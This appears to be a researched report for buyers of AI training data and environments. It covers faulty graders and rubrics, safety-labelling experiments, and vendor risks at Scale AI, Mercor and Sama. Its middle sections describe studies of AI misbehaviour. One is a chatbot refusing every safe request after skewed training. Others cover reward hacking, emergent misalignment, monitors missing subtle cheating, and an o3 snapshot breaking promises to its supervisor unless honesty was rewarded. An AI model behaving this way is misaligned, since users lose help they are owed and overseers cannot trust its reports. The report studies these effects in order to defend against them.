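OpenAI's February article recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the next day, audited 100 of its tasks with the help of a language model. Many tests barely checked the requested feature, and one test required a wrong answer because it came from a version of the software that still had the bug. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher had judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and engineers in a separate review, five per task, had judged 34.1% to be broken. The engineers found incomplete tests more than twice as often as the agents did.

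According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. If a training task had these error rates and a model succeeded in 5% of attempts, about 68% of its rewards would go to wrong solutions. Datacurve reported rates of 0.3% and 1.1%, respectively, for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in the comparison, and it used a language model to judge which solutions were correct.

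Zhang, Bai and colleagues also found DeepSWE's graders to be the strongest they examined. Yet on 36 of 106 tasks, a correct solution still earned full marks after they removed a block of its code. This is compatible with Datacurve's result, because Datacurve used models' ordinary attempts, which may seldom contain this kind of gap, while Zhang, Bai and colleagues searched for gaps the graders would miss. RL training also searches for whatever earns a reward, so a buyer should ask for both kinds of test.

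Environments meant for training look worse in audits. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer judged only 35.8%, 10.1% and 3.3% of the tasks in three collections of command-line tasks to be free of faults. In each collection, the most common fault was a grader that was too weak. The paper warns that the reviewer missed some faults and reported others that didn't exist. The collections also may not resemble what vendors sell.

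AI reviewers raise many doubtful complaints. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues audited 82 tasks from another test set, Agents' Last Exam, their AI auditor reported 723 possible faults. A second AI agent tried to refute each one, and 158 remained. The researchers could test 70 of these by running a solution, which confirmed 36 faults in 27 tasks. One grader gave full marks to a medical survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times. A buyer who wants a vendor to repair a grader should send a solution that gets the wrong score, since a written complaint is easier to dispute.

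Graders that use rubrics need a different check, because the criteria may be wrong even if the judge applies them perfectly. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that partial credit can reward answers that are confidently wrong. In its example, a user asks for help to "improve my Spanish", and a rubric based on the literal words may reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, whatever the user's level. The rubric writers in that project therefore read several answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing criteria.

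A rubric with good criteria can still favor worse answers if its weights are wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 48 rubrics written by experts and found that 10 gave more of the score to requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential. Suppose a rubric for Mercor's oil-tanker task gave 10 points for the correct maximum liability and 6 points for each of five presentation criteria. An answer that met all five presentation criteria but gave the wrong figure would score 30 out of 40, while an answer with the right figure that met only two of them would score 22. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because it would only apply the same weights more consistently.

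## How defective training data changes a model's safety: controlled experiments

Training a model with a wrongly weighted rubric makes it worse at the tasks the rubric scores. Buyers of safety-relevant data also need to know whether the model behaves worse outside those tasks. Researchers test this by training one model on data with a known fault and comparing it with a model trained on data without that fault.

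### Gaps in safety instructions

OpenAI accidentally found one such fault while collecting preference data on how a chatbot should answer dangerous requests. In one experiment, annotators ranked replies to people who wrote about harming themselves. Some preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* to show that annotators fall back on their own preferences where instructions have gaps.

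A more serious gap appeared in the main project, even though its annotators had several months of experience with similar work and detailed scoring guidelines. For each request, they collected four replies and rated them from 1 to 7. If the chatbot was supposed to refuse, a short, polite refusal scored 7 and a reply with forbidden content scored 1. The researchers added these ratings to a much larger set of helpfulness data, trained a reward model on the combined set, and used the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot then refused every safe request in the test set.

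The researchers asked for varied replies but didn't specify how many of the safe requests should come with an example of a needless refusal, and only a third did. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety ratings made up only 1% of its training data.

Every rating could have been correct, so an audit of individual labels might have missed the fault. The buyer could have found it before training by counting how many safe requests had a low-rated refusal among their four replies. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by replacing one of the poorer replies to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retrained the chatbot. This accident is unusually good evidence for buyers because nobody planted the fault, although it comes from one project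 at one developer.

### Scoring replies against written rules

The same team then tried to replace most of the human ratings with written rules. They broke the safety policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the training software combines these estimates with the ordinary reward for helpfulness:

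total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number describing the reply, usually one of those probabilities, and each w is its weight. The researchers chose the weights to rank synthetic examples of good and bad replies correctly. Suppose a judgemental refusal has a helpfulness reward of 2.0 and a polite one 1.5. If the weight for judgemental language is −1 and the grader assigns a 90% probability that the first reply contains it, that reply's total falls to 1.1 and the polite refusal scores higher.

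Researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. They compared the resulting chatbot with one trained on the repaired human ratings and one trained for helpfulness alone:

| Training data | Replies free of forbidden content | Safe requests answered | Replies free of forbidden content, unsafe public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
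| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Members of the research team judged the replies for the first two columns without knowing which model had written them, and software judged those for the last column. Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into a single score, on which the model trained with written rules gets 97.1 and the one trained with human ratings gets 91.7. But that score gives equal weight to needless refusals and dangerous answers, and the chatbot with no safety data gets 95.8. On the public prompts, the model trained with rules gave roughly four times as many unsafe replies as the one trained with human ratings, or more, depending on which of three automatic checks was used. A buyer who cares mainly about preventing dangerous answers could reasonably prefer the human ratings.

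The clearer advantage of rules is that they are easy to correct. To fix the hotline problem, a developer could add a statement about whether the number suits the user's country, and the change would apply to every later reply. With human ratings, the developer would have to write a new instruction, explain it to the annotators and relabel the old data. Rules can also compensate for faulty human ratings. When the researchers added rules to the reward model trained on human ratings, the share of safe requests that a smaller chatbot answered rose by about 16 percentage points.

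An annotator's odd preference affects only the items that person rates, while a mistake in a rule or in the grader affects every attempt. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%. Smaller graders also led to more needless refusals.

Later methods relied even less on human ratings. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering. The rubrics that vendors now sell resemble the 2024 rules, and both require someone to write down what a good answer is.

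### When annotators disagree about safety

A detailed policy doesn't remove all disagreement. Mu and colleagues had people and software sort the same requests by whether the chatbot should comply or refuse. People agreed with the software on 85% of the requests it marked as safe to answer.

Some disagreements reflect who the annotators are. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) gives the example of a user who suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot that cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of 104 US raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. These groups are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The conversation was also chosen as an illustration,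 so it is weak evidence of how large such gaps usually are.

It does show how a vendor's recruitment can decide a label. The majority vote of three raters drawn from the Black group will be "unsafe" about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three white raters. A buyer that receives only the merged label cannot tell that it depended on whom the vendor hired.

The conversation belongs to a line of research that collects many ratings for each item instead of two or three. One of its main resources is DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part of it has 990 conversations, 173 raters from the United States and India, and an average of 72 answers per question. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports that a diverse group of raters disagrees much more than usual, which calls into question judging raters against a single trusted answer. *Insights on Disagreement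 Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) describes differences between groups for combinations of images and text as well, and *Just a strange pic* (2025) examines the social reasoning people use to judge AI-generated images.

Whether a disagreement between raters is an error depends on what the buyer asked them to do. DICES raters judged whether a reply seemed unsafe to them for any reason. An attentive rater can hardly get that wrong, so a consistent difference between groups is evidence of how people will experience the chatbot. OpenAI's annotators, however, had to apply a policy, so an annotator who gives a 7 to a reply the policy forbids has made a mistake, whatever their background.

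A buyer can usually tell the two apart with a few cheap checks:

- Ask the same people again a week later without showing them their earlier answers. If many change their minds, much of the disagreement is noise.
- Look for a rule that settles the item. If there is one, correct the labels that break it.
- Compare the answers by group and read the reasons. If the same split keeps appearing and both sides give sensible reasons, the buyer has to make a policy decision, and more votes won't make it.

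The usual quality statistics can hide this information. Scoring against a gold answer of "safe" would mark most of the Black raters in the lynching example as inaccurate, and the Dawid-Skene method would give less weight to any minority that often differs from the rest. For perceptions of safety, the buyer should request every individual answer along with the raters' broad demographic groups, and set its own threshold, such as reviewing any reply that half of one group finds unsafe. Ratings alone can't show how a chatbot trained on one group's answers would behave. Testing that would take a training experiment like OpenAI's.

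### From a narrow fault to wider misbehaviour

OpenAI's chatbot refused too much on the subject its training data covered, but other data faults have changed a model's behaviour on subjects the data never mentioned. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

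Another version of the experiment used the same code, but the user in each example asked for insecure code to use in a security lesson. The wider misbehaviour practically disappeared. The model seems to have learned more from the example of an assistant handing over dangerous code without a warning than from the security holes in the code.

The effect, known as emergent misalignment, makes a narrowly trained model misbehave on some questions and not on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They found that the original model's internal activity while it read a test question could help predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. The training had also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for training prompts and test questions, which may be how the fault spreads. Because the effect varies by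 question, a buyer who asks only a handful of safety questions could easily miss the problem.

The researchers also tried different learning schedules to see whether the model could learn the narrow task equally well without the side effect, but they found no strong example of this. A developer therefore can't count on adjusting the learning schedule to make bad data harmless.

Faulty graders pose a different danger from the bad examples that cause emergent misalignment, because the model finds the bad behaviour itself instead of imitating it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four environments with deliberate loopholes: rules that apply only in certain contexts, a flawed stand-in for the real goal, a chance to tamper with the reward, and a model that evaluates its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

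An Anthropic study from November 2025 connects the two dangers. It examined models that learned to hack production training environments, which are closer to what vendors sell than deliberately insecure code examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. According to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), researchers now associate reward hacking with wider misbehaviour, including deception and sabotage of research. Closing a support ticket without refunding the customer is a small failure, but a purchased environment that accepts it rewards the same general habit of getting a pass without doing the work.

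These experiments used high concentrations of defective data. All 6,000 code examples were insecure, whereas only a few percent might be insecure in a competent vendor's delivery. The results show that defective data can cause wider harm, but they don't establish what error rate a contract can safely allow. Someone could also corrupt training data on purpose, so a buyer needs to control who can change a delivery as well as check its quality.

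### Countermeasures

The comparison between insecure code and the same code requested for a lesson suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that permits the shortcut. Taking the shortcut then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn that cheating is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly reduces the spread of misbehaviour, but they cite other work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour outside training. It also does not fix the task, and the model may still learn the shortcut.

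A more obvious approach is to use a monitor, such as a second language model that reads every attempt and penalises cheating. But monitors make mistakes, and training reinforces the cheating they miss. Suppose a model produces 80 obvious hacks and 20 subtle ones, and the monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. Eight obvious hacks and 18 subtle ones would still earn a reward, so subtle hacks would make up 69% of the rewarded hacks, compared with 20% of all hacks.

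Hu and colleagues try to avoid this with a method called GRAFT. When the monitor flags an attempt, the training software stores what the model learns from it in a separate set of parameters instead of penalising the attempt. The developers delete those parameters after training. In the experiments, this could also prevent hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, presumably because obvious and subtle cheating depend on some of the same tendencies. The model still learned the intended task. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors, so a buyer of environments for a large model shouldn't rely on GRAFT yet.

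### Models that side with the grader

A model can behave perfectly in training for the wrong reason. One model might write honest answers because its developers want honesty, and another because it expects the grader to reward honesty. Their answers look the same as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues call the second model a reward-seeker, and they found that changing what a model believes about its grader can distinguish the two.

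The researchers train two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while in the other the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If each copy uses the quotation marks its grader prefers, the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of users'. They keep these preferences out of the prompt because stating them there may reveal the test and change the model's answers.

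The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. An early version described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. To check the final method, the researchers trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

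They then applied it to snapshots from the RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 model, which hadn't had the usual safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little in pairings that didn't involve the grader, such as users against a fictional European law.

In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete a task only by breaking that promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

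| | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot broke its promise | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot broke its promise | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents about completion did not make it more dishonest. The 9% rate is alarming because it suggests that the model was honest only when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

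These results do not show that defective data caused the change, because Højmark and colleagues did not compare o3 with a model trained on better environments. A reward-seeker could emerge even if every grader were correct. Another experiment is closer to faulty data. After gpt-oss-120b had been trained to cheat on tests, the average effect of its beliefs about the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but the researchers had again caused the cheating deliberately.

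The pattern may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026), a participant in an AI safety course reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of RL. Olmo's RL may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce the effect, but the experiment doesn't establish why it was absent.

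### Buying environments from many vendors

Buying from 20 to 30 vendors, as Cai says developers do, may not protect a model from any one vendor's mistakes. In theory, such variety could encourage a more general problem.

RL can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. Suppose that in 10% of its attempts a model speculates about how it will be graded, and that 60% of these attempts pass, compared with 40% of the others. Of every 100 attempts, six with the trait pass and 36 without it. If the next version of the model copied the successful attempts, the trait's share would rise from 10% to 14.3%. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, expresses this as:

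change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Here that is 0.018 ÷ 0.42, or 4.3 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the idea in a very simple artificial model trained with GRPO, in which the trait was only correlated with good actions. As expected, traits became more common when they were positively correlated with reward and rarer when they were negatively correlated with it.

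In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. The hypothesis that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge comes from separate work, *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model.

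An invented example shows why training on more varied environments can favor reward-seeking. In each environment, a model can earn reward through a trick that works only there or through a general habit of working out what the grader wants. The habit starts out 1,000 times rarer than each trick, and both become twice as common for every 100 attempts that reward them. The buyer's budget covers 2,000 attempts. With one environment, the trick and the habit both double 20 times, so the habit remains 1,000 times rarer. With ten environments of 200 attempts each, each trick doubles only twice, while the habit is rewarded in all ten and still doubles 20 times. It ends up about 260 times as common as any one trick. In the *Physics of RL* model, too, reward-seeking can dominate with enough variety, even if it is very rare at first. Both the example and the toy model are simplifications and can't be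 used to predict how much variety would make reward-seeking dominate in a real model.

By the same arithmetic, training also favours honest general skills, such as reading instructions carefully. Reward-seeking scores the same as honest work where the grader is right, and higher where the grader can be fooled. Better graders therefore remove the advantage of reward-seeking, but they don't make training favour honest work over it. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about adding more kinds of tasks, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will do well on those too.

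A buyer still has reasons to use several vendors, but it should look for weaknesses they share. If 30 vendors all sell graders that accept a closed ticket or a confident report of success as proof that a task was done, the model is in effect practising the same trick in 30 settings. Separate audits would make this look like 30 small problems. The buyer should classify grader faults the same way for all vendors and first repair those that affect the most vendors, even if other faults are more common at a single vendor.

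Nobody outside the developers can say how often purchased data causes wider misbehaviour. To measure this, researchers would need a representative sample of deliveries, including those with ordinary faults, and models trained with and without each delivery. Most experiments have used faults that researchers created or selected. The two main exceptions are OpenAI's accidental refusals and the o3 run, and the o3 run can't be traced to any particular vendor or fault.

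A buyer can run a small version of the missing experiment on its own data. It trains one model on environments from all its vendors and another with one vendor's tasks replaced by an equal amount of training on the other vendors' tasks. It then runs both models on safety tests that no vendor supplied, including some on subjects far from the training tasks. If the true rates of misbehaviour were 5% and 2%, the buyer would need about 590 independent test prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need several training runs for each model, because RL results vary a lot from run to run. Repeating this for each of 30 vendors would be expensive, so the buyer could start by leaving out a third of them at a time and look more closely only at a group whose removal makes the model behave better.

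## Dependence on vendors: case reports of breaches, ownership changes and interrupted work

A buyer can lose a vendor, or its trust in one, with little warning. Since mid-2025, Meta has bought almost half of Scale AI, which also worked for Meta's competitors. Attackers have breached Mercor through widely used software. Sama, a labelling company with a large office in Nairobi, has begun to liquidate.

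The evidence about these events comes from news reports and company statements, which can establish what happened and in what order, but not how common such failures are. Reporters write about well-known companies in trouble, and confidentiality agreements hide most contracts. Nobody publishes the number of contracts that ran without incident, so a failure rate can't be calculated. None of the reports includes measurements of a buyer's data from before and after the event, so any effect on labels has to be inferred.

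### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board, according to Fortune (2025).

Meta's non-voting shares don't let it direct Scale, but Scale's other customers were more worried that Meta could learn their plans. They often gave Scale private data and unreleased products for its annotators to work on. This account comes from a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, which Ada Derana republished as *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025).

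According to the same story, Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Google now intended to leave and spoke to several of Scale's rivals that week. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI wanted to leave. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment.

A few days later, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was phasing out its work with Scale, although its finance chief had just said the work would continue (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). The spokesperson said the phase-out had begun before Meta's investment, because OpenAI needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer. Google had also been looking for other vendors for more than a year. The deal therefore probably sped up departures that were already under way.

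Jason Droege, then Scale's interim chief executive, wrote in an open letter that Scale was still independent and that its commitment to protecting customer data had not changed. In July he said that Meta had no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Customers can't easily check this, because the labels they receive would look the same even if a competitor had learned their plans. The conflict of interest also continued after the deal, as Wang was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer in December 2026, according to 新浪财经.

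Owning a large stake in a vendor doesn't guarantee good data. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that some researchers at Meta, which had bought about half of Scale AI, thought Scale's data was poor. Meta disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who was right without error rates for the data.

Scale has since shrunk the part of its business that serves AI developers. It laid off hundreds of people after the investment, and a spokesperson said the aim was to move faster and deliver better products to those customers (TechRepublic, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*). Francis deSouza took over as chief executive in August 2026. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets his appointment as a turn towards corporate customers. After the December job cuts in the team that serves AI developers, Scale said it was still investing in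 that business.

It is unclear which of Meta's rivals still buy from Scale. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the developers the team served, although both were reportedly leaving 18 months earlier. Any developer that remains should ask whether the people who knew its project are still there.

### The attack on Mercor

The attack on Mercor began with other companies' software. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), attackers first compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security holes. This gave them the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. On March 27, 2026, they used those details to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys from computers that ran them. These versions were available for only about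 40 minutes.

What the attackers took is less certain than how they got in:

| Point | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor's own statement | Confirmed |
| About four terabytes of data leaked, including source code and recorded interviews | Court filings and the attackers | Claimed |
| Personal details of more than 40,000 people were exposed | A lawsuit filed on April 1 | Alleged |
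| AI developers' labelling rules and training methods leaked | Reporting by Wired | Possible |

Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and said nothing in public. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. In late July, almost four months after the attack, Meta had not resumed work, according to 茄子.

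Mercor kept growing despite the pause. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, and its valuation doubled between October 2025 and November 2026. The revenue figures don't show whether customers were satisfied with its repairs or had nowhere else to find as many experts at short notice.

### Why a stolen rubric matters

A vendor's breach can harm a developer even if nobody steals a model. Developers pay for tasks that their models still fail, so a list of a developer's recent orders indicates where its models are weak and what it plans to build next. Fenkell (2026), writing for Scale, argues in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that training data reflects the priorities of the labs that commissioned it. Scale benefits from presenting itself as the safe choice, but its rivals' customers evidently had the same concern after the Mercor attack.

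A rubric also reflects many hours of expert work. A competitor that obtains one can skip the failed early versions and order similar data from its own vendor.

Exposed safety rubrics carry an additional risk. Suppose a rubric penalizes replies that give the quantities for a dangerous mixture but not replies that describe the equipment. Anyone who reads it learns which question is more likely to get an answer. The developer would have to close the gap, since someone may have noticed it.

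Leaked test material makes a model look safer than it is. If 200 of a developer's 500 test prompts get into the model's training data, the model might answer all 200 correctly but only 70% of the others, for a score of 82%. The developer can discover this by writing new prompts of the same kind and comparing the scores, but it first has to suspect a leak.

### Dependence in both directions

Mercor earns about 91% of its revenue from developers of foundation models, so its revenue would fall quickly if they bought less or built their own teams. The figure combines several developers, so it doesn't measure how much Mercor depends on its largest customer.

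Mercor plans to depend less on foundation-model developers for revenue. According to 茄子's summary of The Information's reporting, Mercor forecasts that start-ups and large companies will bring in more revenue than these developers by 2028, and that the developers' share will be less than a third by 2030. Its fundraising material already lists the bank Citi as a customer.

Mercor also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027. Direct costs per dollar of revenue would have to fall by about a fifth, from 67 cents to 54 cents. Selling the same environment to several customers would achieve some of that without reducing data quality. Paying less for the same work or checking less of it would also raise the margin. A buyer can protect itself against reduced checking by writing the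 number and type of checks into the contract.

A vendor's new customers bring new conflicts of interest. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Scale refuses to sell data to Chinese labs and has turned down revenue as a result, Fenkell writes. That policy protects American developers from Chinese competitors but not from each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all buy from Mercor, whose managers can learn what a good rubric looks like on one project and use that knowledge on the next without copying any files. An exclusive contract covers the tasks themselves, but managers keep what they learned about writing them.

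A vendor that depends on one customer also has a reason to keep bad news from it. If a specification is faulty, the vendor's managers may decide that complaining is riskier than following it. A dismissal at Sama offers indirect evidence of such pressure. After Daniel Motaung tried to organise a union among Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019, his dismissal letter said he had put the relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Both accounts appear in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026).

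### How Sama lost Meta's work

Sama had worked for Meta since 2017. Its later work included labeling images and video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train AI models to interpret what the glasses capture. In February 2026, annotators told two Swedish newspapers that they had watched people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. They had no way to report footage they believed was recorded without consent, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*.

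Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract, saying that Sama did not meet its standards but not specifying which ones. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was punishing the annotators for speaking out. Meta did not respond to the allegation, and no public evidence establishes why it ended the contract.

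On April 16, Sama gave 1,108 people in Nairobi six days' notice of redundancy. Most had worked on the cancelled programme, which Sama had tried to keep, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that Sama promised the workers counselling and said it would continue its main business of data annotation and model evaluation.

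That plan lasted less than seven months. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Losing Meta's contract presumably made the lawsuits harder to survive, although the reports don't show how much each contributed to the closure. Any other customer that had relied on Sama's assurance in April would have needed a new vendor by the end of the year.

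Vendors can also end work for a buyer. In early 2022, Sama dropped a small safety project for OpenAI in which its annotators had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train software to filter such text. The disturbing material made the work hard to continue. Vota writes that most of the roughly three dozen people on the project moved to lower-paid work and the others lost their jobs.

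### Harm to workers and harm to data

These events harmed workers in ways that have little to do with label accuracy. So did Sama's earlier work for Facebook, where moderators reviewed posts rather than producing training data. The Next Web reports that 81% of 144 moderators who were clinically assessed showed severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They were not a random sample, so the share among all moderators may be lower. Sama later said it regretted taking on the work. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings.

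There is also good evidence that jobs at Sama helped people. Vota describes a randomized experiment with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received training and a referral to Sama's office earned 37% more per month than the comparison group. Training without the referral brought no gain after two and a half years. A buyer that leaves a vendor after a scandal may therefore hurt the workers it means to protect.

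In the United States, disputes are more often about pay and unstable work. Contractors in California have sued Scale AI and Surge AI, alleging that the companies misclassified them as self-employed and underpaid them. Scale has disputed the claims. Most such workers are paid only for the hours they work on a project, so they have no income when the buyer pauses it.

More than 30 people who produce training data spoke to 凤凰网 for its feature. Nearly all said projects became more demanding over time while deadlines got shorter and pay fell. Katya, whose first Mercor project ended within days, later did harder work for $8 an hour less. These interviews aren't a survey, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

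Two of the accounts describe pressure on workers leading directly to worse data. One retail expert, whose job was to write requests that a chatbot would fail, had her time limit for each task cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Under the shortest limit, she switched off the software that monitored her computer and asked two chatbots how to make her request harder, so the buyer got a chatbot's guess about where models fail instead of the human expertise it was paying for. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written.

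Chris, a television writer, switched off the same software while he read instructions and finished tasks, working unpaid because he feared that managers would remove him for being slow. His recorded times were therefore too short, though his answers may have been excellent. If a task takes five hours and people record three and a half, the vendor will set the next deadline as if three and a half were enough.

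The companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. Both accounts suggest that the software works poorly when workers can turn it off and have a strong reason to. The accounts and lawsuits give reason to check the data for damage, but they don't prove that any occurred, because none of them includes an audit of labels. The harm to workers matters whether or not the data was damaged.

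### What an interruption does to safety data

An invented example shows how these events could affect a safety dataset. A developer pays a vendor to rate 20,000 chatbot replies to questions about medicines. The specification forbids helping anyone take an overdose but doesn't cover carers who ask for the maximum safe dose. About 600 questions are of this kind.

In the second week, the vendor's team leader decides that the chatbot should answer carers. She posts the decision in the vendor's chat channel and her annotators follow it consistently, but nobody adds it to the specification. After 12,000 ratings, the vendor closes and the team disbands.

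The developer gives the specification and the remaining 8,000 replies to a second vendor. The new annotators don't know about the decision and rate refusals higher. The finished dataset now contains 360 ratings that favour answering carers and 240 that favour refusing them. As with the bicycles in the street project, an audit of the whole dataset could easily miss the conflict, because the 240 ratings are only 1.2% of the total.

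Suppose testers notice that the chatbot often refuses carers. If the first team were still at work, the developer could ask what rule it had used and get an answer that day. Without that team, the developer has to find the conflict in the ratings, choose a rule and train new people to apply it. On a contract like the one Lambert sketches, where the first weeks are for calibration, reliable corrections might take a month. The developer can't hire back the old team because it never learned the annotators' names. Mercor's contracts also forbid workers to identify a client, even to colleagues, so a former annotator might not know whom to warn.

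When a large team disbands, its staff take a lot of experience with them. In 2020, annotators at Sama's Nairobi office had worked there for an average of 25 months, according to the research Vota cites. If the 1,108 people made redundant had the same average tenure, they had about 2,300 years of experience combined. Much of it was probably general skill they could use elsewhere, but their knowledge of one customer's edge cases was useful only to that customer.

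Responsibility is also unclear. The first vendor made a sensible decision but didn't share it, and the second followed the document it received. The developer wrote that document but may never have known that a decision was missing. The contract should therefore make one named person at the developer responsible for every safety rule, including those a vendor proposes. Annotators also need a way to reach that person directly. Sama's annotators had no such channel for the footage from the glasses, and Meta learned of the dispute from the newspapers.

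### Choosing who does the work

Every way of organising the work involves some kind of dependence:

| Arrangement | Best case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One outside vendor | Hires hundreds of people or rare experts within weeks and learns the project well | One breach, sale or insolvency can stop everything |
| In-house team | Keeps knowledge and secrets inside the company, with quick answers to doubtful cases | Slow to expand, and expensive when there is little work |
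| Several vendors | The buyer can compare their work and move quickly | More people hold the specification, and each vendor has to learn it |
| AI-generated labels | Fast to correct, and people see less disturbing material | Repeats one model's mistakes at scale |

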